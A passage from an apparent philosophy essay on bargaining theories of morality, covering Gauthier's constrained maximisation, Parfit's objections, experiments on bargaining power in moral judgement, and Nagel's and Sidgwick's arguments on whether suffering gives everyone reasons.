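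Some of these patterns are exploitative. Suppose B leaves her box every week, while A leaves his in only three weeks out of five. A averages 2.4 and B averages 1.2. If B protests by keeping her box, A stops trading for good and her average falls to 1, so she has a reason to put up with the unequal trade.

Her position is worse if A can do more than refuse to trade. Suppose he can beat her whenever she keeps her box, losing little himself, and that a beating is as bad for her as losing 2. If she keeps her box, she now ends up at −1, so she does better to hand over every box and get nothing in return. A has a reason to carry out the beatings as long as they make her go on handing over boxes. Exploiters can also punish one another for treating the victims decently, as people did under the racial contract that Mills described.

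B's compliance is rational in the same sense that honest trade was. So repeated dealing can explain why people keep to a norm, but it gives us no reason to think the norm is good. It also gives the Foole no reason to be honest when he has a single chance to cheat a stranger in secret.

### Becoming someone who keeps agreements

Gauthier once thought the Foole could not be answered. In 1967 he wrote that a person who needs a non-moral reason for being moral cannot have one. By his 1983 lecture he had decided that this was wrong, and that egoism harms the egoist even in a single exchange.

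An egoist makes the most of every opportunity, but the sort of person he is affects which opportunities he gets. Suppose B can tell what A is like. If A is the sort of person who would keep his box, B will keep hers, and A will get 1. If both are disposed to leave their boxes for people who will do the same, and both can see this, they will each get 2. Gauthier calls someone with this disposition a constrained maximiser. She keeps her box when she expects the other person to cheat, but when she expects the other person to cooperate, she cooperates too, even though she could get more by cheating.

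Gauthier calls the choice to become a cooperator "the egoist's last act as an egoist". He insists that the argument does not depend on reputation and would apply to someone who knew she would face just one such exchange in her life.

The argument depends on how well people can read each other. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier described people as translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. To work out how good this judgement has to be, we can rescale the payoffs so that a successful cheat gets 1 and his victim gets 0. Two people who cooperate get u2 each, and two who defect get u1 each. A share r of the population are constrained maximisers, and the rest are defectors. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and let q be the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a defector for another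 constrained maximiser and gets cheated. In all other meetings, both parties defect.

A constrained maximiser can always count on u1, except that she sometimes gains by cooperating and sometimes loses to a cheat. Her expected payoff is

u1 + rp(u2 − u1) − (1 − r)q·u1.

A defector gets u1 unless he meets a constrained maximiser and fools her, so he expects

u1 + rq(1 − u1).

If we subtract u1 from both, move the losses to cheats to the defector's side, and divide by rq(u2 − u1), we find that the constrained maximiser does better when

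p/q > (1 − u1)/(u2 − u1) + (1 − r)u1/(r(u2 − u1)).

On the right-hand side, (1 − u1)/(u2 − u1) is the ratio of what a cheat gains to what honest partners gain. The rest reflects the risk of meeting a defector, which falls as constrained maximisers become more common.

For the boxes, u2 is 2/3 and u1 is 1/3. If half the population are constrained maximisers, the right-hand side is 2 + 1, or 3. To do better than defectors, they must therefore recognise each other more than three times as often as defectors fool them. Suppose p is 0.9 and q is 0.2. A constrained maximiser then expects 0.45 and a defector 0.40. If q rises to 0.3 they do equally well, and above 0.3 defectors do better.

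The threshold also depends on how many people already cooperate. It is about 2.1 when nine tenths of the population are constrained maximisers and 11 when only a tenth are. Gauthier accepted that the advantage of cooperating depends on such facts. But if p is four times q, constrained maximisation pays only when more than a third of the population practise it. Below that level, a rational newcomer should become a defector, which makes cooperation pay even less for the next one. The same reasoning would therefore keep a society honest or dishonest, depending on how it started.

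Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined Gauthier's model to allow for people exploiting one another by accident, but argued that it still applies only to a single actor entering a population of simple rule-followers. The formula takes r as fixed, which makes sense when one person joins people whose habits are already set. If everybody is choosing a disposition at once, r depends on what they choose, so nobody can use the formula to find the right choice.

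It is also doubtful that constrained maximisation is the most advantageous disposition. The philosopher Peter Danielson designed computer programs that could inspect each other's code before playing the prisoner's dilemma. One of them, the reciprocal cooperator, cooperates only with players who will cooperate if it does and defect if it doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it does as well as constrained maximisation against defectors, constrained maximisers and copies of itself, and better against unconditional cooperators, because it cheats them. In the swap, it would get 3 from such a person instead of 2. If we should have whichever disposition is most advantageous, we should apparently be ready to cheat people who would cooperate with us whatever we did.

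### The skilled deceiver

The condition uses one value of q for everybody, but some people are much better liars than others. With r still at a half and p at 0.9, suppose defectors would fool A one time in five if he were a constrained maximiser. He would then expect 0.45, as before. As a defector, he would expect more than that if he could fool more than 35 per cent of the constrained maximisers he met, and 0.5 if he could fool half of them.

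Someone that good at lying has no reason to reform. Even an ordinary liar has less reason to be honest with people who are easily fooled. A swindler who could never get a false promise past a banker might easily fool a confused widower, so on this argument he has more reason to deal honestly with the banker. Most of us would say the widower's confusion makes cheating him worse.

Gauthier replied in 1983 that pretence may fail because other people are too perceptive, or because keeping it up is too great a strain. Both problems are real, but their seriousness varies from person to person. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, reports that Gauthier later gave up the claim that we cannot deceive others, and argued instead that we would gain more from being able to promise sincerely than we would lose by keeping promises we could have broken. Parfit could not see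 what someone whose insincerity nobody notices would gain from promising sincerely, apart from a quiet conscience. He thought Gauthier needed the claim he had given up.

Capraro and Halpern (2016) use translucency to explain cooperation differently. In their account, a player may believe that if he switches to cheating, the other player could notice, perhaps by sensing his guilt. Suppose B plans to leave her box but would keep it if she sensed that A had decided to cheat, and A thinks she would sense it with probability t. Cheating then gives him 3 with probability 1 − t and 1 with probability t, for an average of 3 − 2t. Honesty gives him 2, so he should be honest if t is more than a half. A is still doing what he expects to benefit him most, so he needs no special disposition. This may explain a good deal of everyday honesty, but someone confident that he can hide his intentions will set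 t close to zero.

### From having the disposition to acting on it

Suppose A is bad at lying and has sensibly become a constrained maximiser. B has recognised this and has already left her box. A can now leave his or keep it. It was rational for him to acquire the disposition to leave it, but we can still ask whether it is rational to act on that disposition when he would gain by keeping the box.

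In 1979 Gauthier held that if it is rational to make an agreement, it is rational to keep it. He later argued that it is rational to act on a disposition if having it is best for you, even when the act itself is bad for you. Parfit disagreed. He imagined two people on a desert island who can see each other's dispositions. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both, hoping to make the other his slave. She protects herself by becoming someone who ignores all threats, since there is no point in threatening such a person. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to set off the bomb unless she gives him a coconut. If she acts on her disposition and ignores him, both of them will die.

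Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational for her to refuse. He later added the condition that she must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition to ignore threats made her life go better. Parfit changed the case to satisfy this condition. In his new version, ignoring threats once saved her life, so the disposition has been worth having on the whole, and a rescue party has just landed. Gauthier's new condition still implies that she should die rather than hand over a coconut, even though handing it over would soon set her free.

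Gauthier could say instead that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it is good for you. That gives the right answer about the coconut, but it undermines his account of promises. Being trustworthy helps A while B is deciding whether to deal with him. Once she has left her box and he can take it quickly and secretly, he would do better to be untrustworthy for a few minutes.

An example from the debate over Gauthier's theory raises the same doubt without any threats. Eccentric Ed offers you ten million dollars to press a button that will make you disposed, for the next four hours, to tear out a clump of your own hair whenever you hear someone shout "Eureka!" You press it, collect the money and go home, where your roommate solves her jigsaw puzzle and shouts the word. Pressing the button was clearly rational, but tearing out your hair now would only hurt, since you already have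 the money.

A defender of Gauthier can point out that the cases differ. Ed paid you for pressing a button, whatever you did afterwards, whereas B left her box only because she expected A to leave his. That difference does make keeping a promise look more sensible than tearing out your hair. People who favour updateless choice, which means acting on the policy that would have looked best before you learned your situation, would build on it. But B was responding to her reading of A's character, and what he does now cannot change that reading. Parfit argues that in such cases the disposition alone gets us the benefit, and the acts that follow, which leave us worse off, are unwelcome side effects.

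Gauthier also argued that it would be better for us to believe his theory of rationality than the ordinary self-interest theory. Parfit answers that a belief can be useful and false. He also reports an objection by the philosopher Shelly Kagan to an early version of the argument, in which Gauthier used the self-interest theory to recommend his own. If the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two are incompatible. If the self-interest theory is false, its support for Gauthier's theory doesn't matter.

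I think Parfit wins this part of the argument, at least on the self-interested assumptions Gauthier began with. How much this hurts Gauthier's argument depends on what we want it to show. Parfit agrees that people who cannot deceive others have good reason to become trustworthy, and a society of trustworthy people will keep its bargains whether or not philosophers call this rational. But the Foole wanted a reason to keep a covenant he has already made, and Gauthier has only given him a reason to have become trustworthy beforehand.

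Gauthier eventually rejected the orthodox theory of rational choice he had started from, according to a review of his selected writings, *Rational Deliberation*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. On his later theory, rational people aim at outcomes where nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off, so leaving your box is the rational choice. This avoids Parfit's objection. But in 1983 Gauthier had recommended his argument as a way to fight the egoist "on his own ground", and an egoist has no obvious reason to accept the new theory.

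### Agreements nobody made

The agreement between A and B is real, but the bargain that is supposed to justify morality is imaginary. In Gauthier's 1983 lecture, the parties to this bargain choose their principles before any social structure exists, so each brings only his or her natural assets to it. Ideally rational versions of them do the bargaining, so nobody gains from being a better haggler. The parties do know their own abilities and interests.

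Even if it is always rational to keep the agreements we have made, it doesn't follow that we should keep the ones we would have made. Suppose Ed never came to see you. If he had made his offer, you would have pressed the button, and you would now be disposed to tear out your hair. That gives you no reason to tear it out. Each of us would have signed countless contracts in other situations, and many of them conflict. Gauthier has to explain why the terms of one particular imaginary bargain should matter to people who were never in it.

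He could say that other people will cooperate only with those who keep to these terms. That would give an egoist a real incentive if his partners are worth cooperating with. But the incentive comes from what other people actually insist on, and the folk theorem shows that they could insist on very different terms.

The example of the plundered painkillers shows how much the real and imaginary bargains can differ. Under Gauthier's proviso, A gets 45 doses, although he can now make 70 alone. He might have agreed to 45 before he plundered anything, but he is no longer in that position.

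Gauthier returned to the question in *Twenty-Five On* (2013), written a quarter of a century after *Morals by Agreement*. He accepted that we can never all meet to bargain over the terms of social life. But he argued that if we live by the terms we would have chosen together, we bring society as close as possible to a voluntary association.

This ideal is attractive because none of us chose the society we were born into, and it is some comfort to be able to say that we would have chosen its rules. Someone who already cares about living with others on terms they could accept has a good reason to take Gauthier's imaginary bargain seriously. However, Gauthier set out to find a reason that would hold whatever people cared about, and an egoist need not care about living on such terms. Even someone who cares a little may care more about other things.

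The reply also raises again the question of where fairness comes from. A society could count as nearly voluntary because its members would accept its rules given what they own now, or because they would have accepted them before any plundering. Gauthier prefers the second test, and most people will probably agree, because it is fairer to B. But that is a moral reason. If A does not share it, Gauthier is asking him to give up 25 doses for an ideal that is not among his preferences.

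## Whether people's moral judgements follow bargaining power

An egoist may have no reason to honour an imaginary bargain, but few people are egoists. Perhaps most of us already decide what is right by imagining what the people involved would agree to. This psychological claim could be true even if the historical, metaethical and justificatory claims are all false. Defenders of the bargaining view would still welcome it, because it would mean their view describes the morality people actually have.

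### Imagined agreements and shortcuts

*Resource-rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater and colleagues, is the most developed version of this claim. They use "contractualism" for both Gauthier's and Scanlon's social contract traditions, and they mostly use the Nash solution to illustrate what people would agree to. On their theory, the ideal way to settle a conflict of interest is for everyone affected to negotiate over the case at hand. Since this takes a lot of time and effort, people look for quicker and easier ways to reach roughly the same result. "Resource-rational" means that they put in only as much effort as the decision is worth.

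One easier method is virtual bargaining, in which people imagine the negotiation instead of holding it. If you are hungry and your colleague keeps granola bars in her desk, you might ask yourself whether she would let you have one. A doctor who operates on an unconscious crash victim makes a similar guess about what the patient would want. Applying a rule that people have already settled on, such as waiting your turn in a queue, takes even less effort.

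Levine and colleagues also see utilitarian thinking as a shortcut to a bargain. People can settle how much each person's welfare counts and then choose whatever gives the largest weighted total. A kindergarten teacher, for example, gives his pupils' needs much more weight in the classroom than during the holidays. The shortcut is mathematically possible because every efficient bargain maximises some weighted sum of utilities. But Lieder, Cheung and Maier, in *What is Morality for?*, point out that other theories can explain shortcuts too. A rule against stealing might approximate what people would agree to or what does the most good, and people's use of the rule doesn't show which.

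Virtual bargaining makes more distinctive predictions. *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) asked people about someone who can earn a large sum by painting a neighbour's house blue while the neighbour is out of reach. The usual rule is that you don't paint other people's houses. A model that permits the painting if the neighbour's share of the money is large enough that he would have agreed fitted participants' judgements better than models based only on rules or on total welfare. *Contractualist Moral Decision Making* (Le Pargneux, 2021) turned the dilemma into a game with real money and 2,764 participants, and again found choices that were hard to explain by rules or consequences alone.

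The theory also predicts that people will imagine a negotiation when the stakes are high or the situation is unusual, and otherwise follow the rule. *Resource‐Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* tested the prediction about stakes. About a third of participants imagined a negotiation only when the stakes were high, as predicted. Another third applied the rule regardless of the stakes, and the rest always imagined a negotiation. So most participants imagined a negotiation at least some of the time, but only a minority did so in the way that is efficient according to the theory.

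The outcome of an imagined negotiation depends on where it starts. The neighbour is away and cannot stop anyone from painting his house, so if his share depended only on what he could do at that moment, the painter could keep all the money. The judgement that he is owed a share makes more sense if the house is his and he is entitled to refuse. But he could also sue when he gets home, so we can't tell from this case whether people care about his right to refuse or his power to retaliate. Levine and colleagues generally assume that people can walk away from a negotiation without interference, which the captive on the island cannot do, and they leave coercion to future work.

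### Who should go down the well

Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well, and Sam has dropped a cheap watch down the same one. To get them back, one man has to climb down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. Frank has less bargaining power because he loses more if neither climbs down. If moral judgements follow bargaining power, people should find it more acceptable for Sam to ask Frank to go down than for Frank to ask Sam.

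Le Pargneux and Cushman (2024), in *Bargaining power, outside options, and moral judgment*, reported three preregistered studies of such cases with 1,616 participants. Their full paper, *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, extends the series to five studies and 3,025 people, all recruited online in the United States. In the first study, each participant read seven stories and rated how appropriate it would be for one character to ask the other to do the unpleasant task, on a scale from 0 to 100 with 50 meaning neither appropriate nor inappropriate. The character asking was randomly either the stronger or the weaker one in each story. In the second study, participants considered a character who refuses, so that the other has to do the task.

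In most of these stories the characters differed in how much they stood to lose. The fifth study used new stories in which they differed in what alternatives they had. For instance, Brian and George both want to close a deal, but Brian could make a similar one with someone else, while George has no other partner and his company is at risk. The table gives average ratings, which for the new stories combine answers to five moral questions. The last column gives the effect size, Cohen's d, which is the difference in standard deviations.

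| What the character does | Source of the power difference | Stronger character | Weaker character | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the other to do the task | Mainly stakes | 60.3 | 42.1 | 0.67 |
| Refuses to do the task | Mainly stakes | 53.2 | 32.2 | 0.81 |
| Asks the other to do the task | Alternatives | 54.5 | 51.9 | 0.13 |
| Refuses to do the task | Alternatives | 40.9 | 31.9 | 0.44 |

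A stronger position made the same request more acceptable, but the size of the effect varied widely. In one story, two colleagues needed a client's signature, and one had to rush to the airport to get it. Participants rated the request's acceptability at 73 when it came from the colleague with no bonus at stake and 30 when it came from the one who would earn $100,000. In another story, two painters had to decide who would run through the rain to save their pictures. The ratings were 53 and 49, and the difference was not statistically significant.

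The ratings also suggest that people excused the stronger character more than they approved of him. They rated his refusal close to neutral in the original stories and below neutral in the new ones. They rated the weaker character's refusal close to "somewhat inappropriate" in both. In a further study, participants thought the weaker character was a worse person for refusing.

The size of the gap in bargaining power had little effect on ratings, though Le Pargneux and Cushman had expected it to matter also. In their third study, the weaker character always refused, and only his stakes changed. His average rating was 32.8 when his position was least weak, 30.8 in the middle and 31.3 when it was weakest. Refusing to go to the airport was rated 25 with a $1,000 bonus at stake and 21 with $100,000.

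This is less of a problem for a bargaining account than it seems, because the Nash solution has a ceiling in cases like these. Let f be what the ring is worth to Frank and s what the watch is worth to Sam, each measured in units of how much that man would dislike getting muddy. Suppose they can draw lots, and Frank goes down with probability p. The product of their gains is

(f − p)(s − 1 + p).

It is largest when p = ½ + (f − s)/2, as long as this is between 0 and 1. If s is 2 and f is 2.4, Frank should go down with probability 0.7. If f is 3, he should always go, and a more precious ring makes no further difference. A $1,000 bonus probably outweighs the bother of a taxi ride, so even the smallest gap in that story may have been enough to raise the probability to 1.

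If both men dislike mud equally, a simple utilitarian would have no reason to send one rather than the other, because the total gain is the same whoever goes. The results therefore count against the idea that people only add up welfare, but they don't show that people defer to power as such. Participants may just have thought that whoever benefits most should do the work. Frank gets a wedding ring back and Sam gets a cheap watch, so it seems fair for Frank to get muddy. The same reasoning applies to George, who gains more from the deal than Brian because his alternatives are worse.

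Le Pargneux and Cushman consider this a serious rival explanation, and suggest that people might use the principle as a shortcut to the outcome of a negotiation. They also concede that the principle may be one that no one could reasonably reject, which is Scanlon's test. If so, Scanlon's followers could accept the results without giving power any moral weight. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need cases where the stronger party also benefits more.

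### Sharing by agreement and sharing by gift

Later experiments show more clearly that people judge the same inequality differently in different settings. In *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025) asked people with no stake in the outcome for the morally best way to split a fixed amount of money between two parties. The parties were in a take-it-or-leave-it negotiation in one study and could trade with a third party in another. Participants overwhelmingly favoured the better-placed party in both studies, and standard bargaining models predicted their answers precisely. When the money was a donation, participants instead favoured equality or the worse-off party.

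A preprint of this work, *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral intuitions about resource divisions*, reports 887 participants. *Hard bargains and even splits* reports the same pattern among 6,304 people in nine countries, so the pattern is not limited to Americans.

The painkiller case shows how these judgements could fit together. If A and B have to agree on how to divide the 100 doses they make together, this pattern suggests that many people would think it right for A, who can make more alone, to get more. If a charity gives them the 100 doses, the same people would probably favour an equal split or give more to B. A can make more alone in both cases, but he can use that to hold out for better terms only in the first.

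The negotiation results are better evidence for the bargaining account than the well story, because money can be divided finely enough to compare people's answers with a predicted share. The donation results make it hard to extend the account to all of morality. Recipients of a gift have nothing to bargain with, yet people's judgements tend to favour those who have less, which is the opposite of what we would expect if moral concern simply followed power. However, the recipients differ from the captive in an important way, because someone has already decided to give them something.

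### The largest sum or the largest product

Experiments by Moore and colleagues bear on the formula itself. They asked people to advise a local health department on three proposals that would affect three groups of equal size. The proposals would cut the cost of a medical visit, the wait for an appointment or the travel time, or add years of life. In one scenario, the first proposal would save one group $1 per visit and the other two groups $101 each, while the second would save every group $51. The first has the larger sum of savings, 203 against 153, but the second has the larger product, 132,651 against 10,201. The third proposal was worse by both measures.

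Such conflicts are rare when the options are simple. Moore and colleagues built 19,657 scenarios using only the values 1, 51 and 101, and the proposal with the highest sum differed from the one with the highest product in 162 of them. When they drew values at random from 1 to 101, this happened about 17 per cent of the time. In three existing datasets of moral and social judgements, the rate ranged from 0.7 to 15 per cent.

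Participants were divided into four groups of 102. One group saw only the numbers, and the others also saw a chart showing each proposal's sum as an area, a chart showing its product as the volume of a box, or both. When different proposals had the largest sum and the largest product, 54 per cent of responses without a chart favoured the largest product and 17 per cent the largest sum. With charts, 67 to 76 per cent favoured the largest product and 11 to 18 per cent the largest sum. The charts also seem to have helped people understand the task. When the same proposal had both the largest sum and the largest product, only 42 per cent of responses without a chart picked it, compared with at least 64 per cent with one.

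Participants preferred the product to a rule that subtracts a penalty for inequality from the sum, at every penalty size for which the two rules disagreed. They also preferred it to a rule based only on the worst-off group. This suggests they were not simply choosing the most equal option.

However, a utilitarian can explain much of this result. The participants saw dollars, days, minutes and years, not amounts of welfare, and a second $50 may do a person less good than the first. Suppose the benefit of a saving grows with its square root. The total benefit is then about 21.1 for the uneven proposal and 21.4 for the even one, so a utilitarian would also choose the even one. As Moore and colleagues note, maximising the product of the outcomes is equivalent to maximising the sum of their logarithms. A utilitarian who thinks welfare rises with the logarithm of these quantities would therefore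 always choose the proposal with the highest product.

Participants might also have answered differently if asked which proposal was right. They were asked to choose the "best compromise", and a proposal that leaves one group with almost nothing is hardly a compromise, even if it does the most good. The study could not test whether people give more to the powerful, because the three groups were the same size and started from the same baseline.

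Moore and colleagues gave the same problems to several language models. The best performer, GPT-4, favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But in three of the four conditions for the scenarios built from 1, 51 and 101, it did no better than chance at choosing the proposal that both rules favoured, so it may have reached its answers differently from people.

### People with nothing to offer

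None of these experiments puts anyone in the captive's position. Frank can refuse to go down the well, leaving Sam without his watch, and George can walk away from the deal. Le Pargneux and Cushman studied only arrangements that benefit both sides, and they expect people to condemn a mafia boss who uses his power for extortion. If they are right, people accept the advantages of power only within limits set by something other than the balance of power.

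Some evidence suggests that people can judge a bargain immoral even when theorists call it rational. In *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, Malter and Metcalfe asked participants directly about two such outcomes. More than 80 per cent thought one was immoral, and a plurality thought the same of the other. Two scenarios are too few to establish how common this reaction is, but they show that predicting what people will agree to is different from predicting what they will approve of.

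Levine and colleagues accept that their theory does not cover everything. Many people think it wrong to employ a desperate worker on terrible terms, even though the worker is better off with the job than without it. Many also believe that people with little or no bargaining power have basic rights. Parents feel bound to care for infants, who have less to bargain with than anyone, and Levine and colleagues attribute this to natural selection. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that they still understate the problem, because people also make moral judgements about animals and about people not yet born.

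They suggest two ways in which concern for the powerless might still come from bargaining. One is reputation. People may treat the powerless well in order to look like good partners to those who can bargain. That could explain why we condemn the man on the island, since other people can see our reaction even though nobody can see him. It doesn't explain why someone would feel the same horror in private, unless the habit persists even when it does nothing for their reputation.

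The other suggestion is that people apply their shortcuts too broadly. A shopkeeper who is polite to regular customers may be just as polite to a tourist who will never come back. Similarly, someone might learn not to be cruel by dealing with people who can retaliate, and then apply the same rule to the captive.

This explanation fits poorly with the rest of the theory, which predicts that people will think harder when the stakes are high and the case is unusual, as they are in the island case. If a person who condemns the man worked out what he and the captive would agree to, given what each can do to the other, she would find that he doesn't need an agreement, and her condemnation should weaken. If it stayed as strong, we would have good reason to doubt that it was only a shortcut applied too broadly. None of the experiments above tested this.

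Levine and colleagues could reply that she should imagine a fairer negotiation, in which the captive is free to refuse. He would certainly refuse to be tormented, so this gives the right answer, but it assumes a power he does not have on the island. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, object that the theory conflates contractarianism with contractualism, and argue that we need standards of fairness beyond strategic self-interest to explain how people judge unequal dealings. The captive's case supports them, because the theory matches our judgement of it only if the imagined negotiation starts from something fairer than the actual balance of power.

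A moral belief can be widespread and wrong. People living under the racial contract that Mills described may have sincerely thought it right for those with less power to do the unpleasant work. Le Pargneux and Cushman worry that their own results show a milder version of this. If people are lenient towards the strong and strict with the weak, their moral judgements may help to keep unfair arrangements going, and they may have to resist some of their intuitions to reduce inequality. Horror at what happens on the island is also an intuition, so someone who thinks that the captive's suffering gives the man a reason to stop needs an argument that doesn't rest on how many people share that horror.

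## The argument that suffering is bad whoever can enforce a rule

One argument that does not depend on how many people share the horror starts from what it is like to be in pain:

1. A person in severe pain finds the pain itself bad, and does not merely want it to stop.
2. Nothing in what makes the pain bad refers to whose pain it is.
3. So the pain gives anyone who can relieve it a reason to do so.

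None of these steps involves an agreement or the power to enforce one. If they are sound, the captive's pain gives the man on the island a reason to stop, just as it would if the captive could hit back. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel gives the best-known defence of this argument in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Sidgwick defended a more ambitious conclusion about a century earlier.

### Finding pain bad

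We can usually give reasons for wanting things, and we often stop wanting them when those reasons no longer hold. Someone who wants to see a film may lose interest after reading a bad review. Wanting severe pain to stop is different. If you put your hand on a hot stove, you don't decide to want the pain to stop, and nobody had to teach you to want it. Nagel thinks you want it to stop because it is bad, and that your wanting doesn't make it bad. He observes that people who seek out pain usually have some further reason, such as guilt.

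Rachels (1998) similarly argues in *Hedonic value* that a person in severe pain has evidence that the experience is bad in some way. Other evidence could outweigh this evidence, and some philosophers suspect that evolution would have made pain seem bad whether or not it was.

Others reverse Nagel's explanation and hold that pain is bad because we dislike it. If they are right, the badness of pain depends on our attitude to it and isn't basic. This would not help the bargaining view much, because the captive dislikes his pain however weak he is, and a preference utilitarian can condemn the torment for that reason. But it would make the rest of Nagel's argument harder to defend. People want many things that give a stranger no reason to help them. If pain matters only because the sufferer wants it to stop, an egoist can more easily say that it matters only to the sufferer.

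### Whether it matters whose pain it is

A woman with a migraine is probably thinking about the throbbing in her head. Nagel argues that her sense that the pain is bad does not depend on the thought that it is *hers*. She can therefore keep the same judgement when she looks at her situation as an outsider would: "This experience ought not to go on, whoever is having it."

Only she feels the migraine, but it doesn't follow that the pain is bad only for her. Being the one who feels it explains why she knows about it more directly than anyone else and why she is usually the most eager to end it.

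Nagel imagines two people with severe burns in neighbouring hospital beds. One of them understands why his own pain gives him a reason to want a painkiller, and why his neighbour's pain gives his neighbour the same reason. But he asks how his neighbour's pain could give *him* a reason to want his neighbour to have a painkiller. Nagel thinks that only someone in the grip of a philosophical theory could ask this, because the obvious answer is that the neighbour's pain is just as awful as his own.

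Philosophers distinguish agent-relative reasons, which refer back to the person who has them, from agent-neutral reasons, which don't. Each person's reason to do what is in his or her own interest is agent-relative, while the reason anyone has to reduce misery in the world is agent-neutral. The patient who asks the question thinks that pain gives only agent-relative reasons. Nagel finds this very odd, because the patient would have to believe that he has a reason to take a painkiller but that, looking at the situation from outside, there is no reason for him to have one.

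An egoist may see nothing odd in one person having a reason that others don't share. Each player in a chess match has a reason to win, but a spectator may have no reason to want either to win. Nagel accepts that many reasons are like this. Lecture notes on his ethics from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) give the examples of climbing Kilimanjaro and learning all of Beethoven's piano sonatas, goals that give reasons only to the people who adopt them. Nagel thinks pain is different, because we don't adopt our aversion to it.

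Thomas Hill finds this contrast between pains and projects plausible in Nagel's own examples but doubts that it holds in general. He may be right, since we may have more reason to save a stranger's life's work from a fire than to relieve someone else's mild toothache. But the argument about the captive depends only on the claim that severe pain gives everyone a reason. According to the lecture notes, Nagel thinks freedom and self-respect also give agent-neutral reasons, so he could object to the captive's confinement even on days when the man leaves him alone.

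A more serious difficulty is that something can affect what reasons an experience gives without being part of the experience. The sound of a fire alarm doesn't refer to anyone in particular, but it gives only the people inside the building a reason to leave. Similarly, even if the woman with the migraine isn't thinking about herself, her reason to relieve the pain may depend on the pain being hers.

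Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objects to Nagel's answer in the hospital case for a related reason. Even if the two patients' pains are equally awful, it doesn't follow that each patient has a reason to want the other's pain to stop. Two people can have equally large debts, and each may have a reason to pay only her own. Carlson argues that Nagel must show that the awfulness itself is agent-neutral, and that Nagel gives no grounds for thinking it is.

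Carlson is right that the conclusion does not follow from the premises by logic alone, and Nagel accepts this. He grants that pain *could* give reasons only to the person who feels it, but he thinks this view is much less reasonable, and that anyone who holds it must explain why the reasons stop there. In the other examples we have an explanation. One person borrowed the money and the other did not, and the fire threatens only the people in the building. For pain, an egoist can say only that one person feels it and the other doesn't. We already knew that, and it is hard to see why it should give everyone else no reason to care about the agony.

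Christine Korsgaard argues for a third option besides subjective and objective values. She holds that values are intersubjective, meaning that they depend on the structure of relations between people. If so, the captive's pain might give the man a reason because of how the two are related, and we would not have to suppose that the pain is bad independently of anyone's point of view. That would change the argument considerably, but it need not bring back the bargaining view, since two people can have claims on each other even if they are not equally strong.

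### What consistency can prove

Many people would accuse the egoist of inconsistency. Magnus Vinding, who writes about the ethics of reducing suffering, gives a short version of this argument in *A convergence of moral motivations*. He knows from his own experience that intense suffering feels bad and is worth avoiding for him, other things being equal. By consistency, he concludes that the same is true for everyone. He presents this as one of his own motives for helping others, not as a proof. He mentions the objection that one's own suffering might differ in some relevant way from other people's, but does not answer it there.

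An egoist can agree that suffering is worth avoiding for everyone, if this means that each person has a reason to avoid their own. To get a reason to help others, we need the stronger claim that everyone has a reason to prevent anyone's suffering. Whether consistency commits us to that claim depends on what we thought gave us a reason to end our own pain, for example when we burned a hand.

| What A thinks about his own pain | What consistency requires him to accept |
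|---|---|
| He has a reason to relieve it because it is his | Everyone has a reason to relieve their own pain |
| He has a reason to relieve it because it is awful | Everyone has a reason to relieve any pain that is as awful |
| He has no reason to relieve it | Nobody has a reason to relieve a pain like his |

Consistency requires A to apply his view to everyone, whatever that view is, so it does not help him choose between the rows. Choosing between them requires going back to Nagel's claim that A finds his pain bad because of what it is like, not because it is his.

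In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding says that a wish to be consistent once misled him on a different question, whether it is bad not to create a happy person. He believed that death is bad because it means less conscious life. Failing to create a happy person also means less conscious life, so he concluded that this must be bad too. He now thinks death is bad because of the suffering and frustrated preferences it involves, and a person who never exists has neither. He was consistent both times, but he reached opposite conclusions because he had changed his mind about why death is bad.

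Sidgwick thought it self-evident that if it would be wrong for B to treat A in a certain way, it is also wrong for A to treat B that way, unless some difference in their natures or circumstances justifies it. But he admitted that this principle does little more than put the burden of proof on someone who treats others in a way he would complain about himself. The man on the island can meet that burden by holding that the strong may do as they like with the weak, and that the captive could rightly torment him if their positions were reversed. He would scream and struggle if that happened, but he would be inconsistent only if he claimed that the captive was wronging him.

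Sidgwick's argument for utilitarianism works only against an egoist who believes that his own happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, perhaps because nature designed him to seek it. That egoist has to accept that another person's equal happiness is just as good. Sidgwick could find no argument to move an egoist who believes only that he ought to seek his own happiness. He thought that denying the "real and fundamental" distinction between one individual and another would contradict common sense, and he could not prove that this distinction should make no difference to a person's ultimate aims. He even agreed with the egoist that it is irrational to sacrifice one's own happiness. Since he also thought it self-evident that we should not prefer our own lesser good to another person's greater good, he concluded that morality would be completely rational only if someone could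 show that these two principles never conflict.

G. E. Moore thought it absurd to call egoism rational. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he asks what Sidgwick could mean by an end that is rational "for himself". In Moore's view, if my happiness is good, it is good absolutely, not just good for me, so everyone has as much reason to promote it as I have. This is a good reply to an egoist who bases his reasons on the goodness of his happiness, but it fails against one who says only that each person has a reason to pursue their own happiness. We can understand that claim as easily as the claim that each chess player has a reason to win.

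Sidgwick had a better challenge to the egoist. If we may ask why anyone should give up happiness for someone else, we may also ask why the egoist should give up a pleasure now for a greater one next year. Hume had argued that the self is only a series of connected experiences. If so, Sidgwick saw no reason why one part of the series should care more about another part than about a different series. An egoist who saves for his old age therefore relies on a principle he cannot prove either. He could choose to care only about the present moment, which few egoists want to do, but then he would have no reason to keep a bargain for the sake of later benefits.

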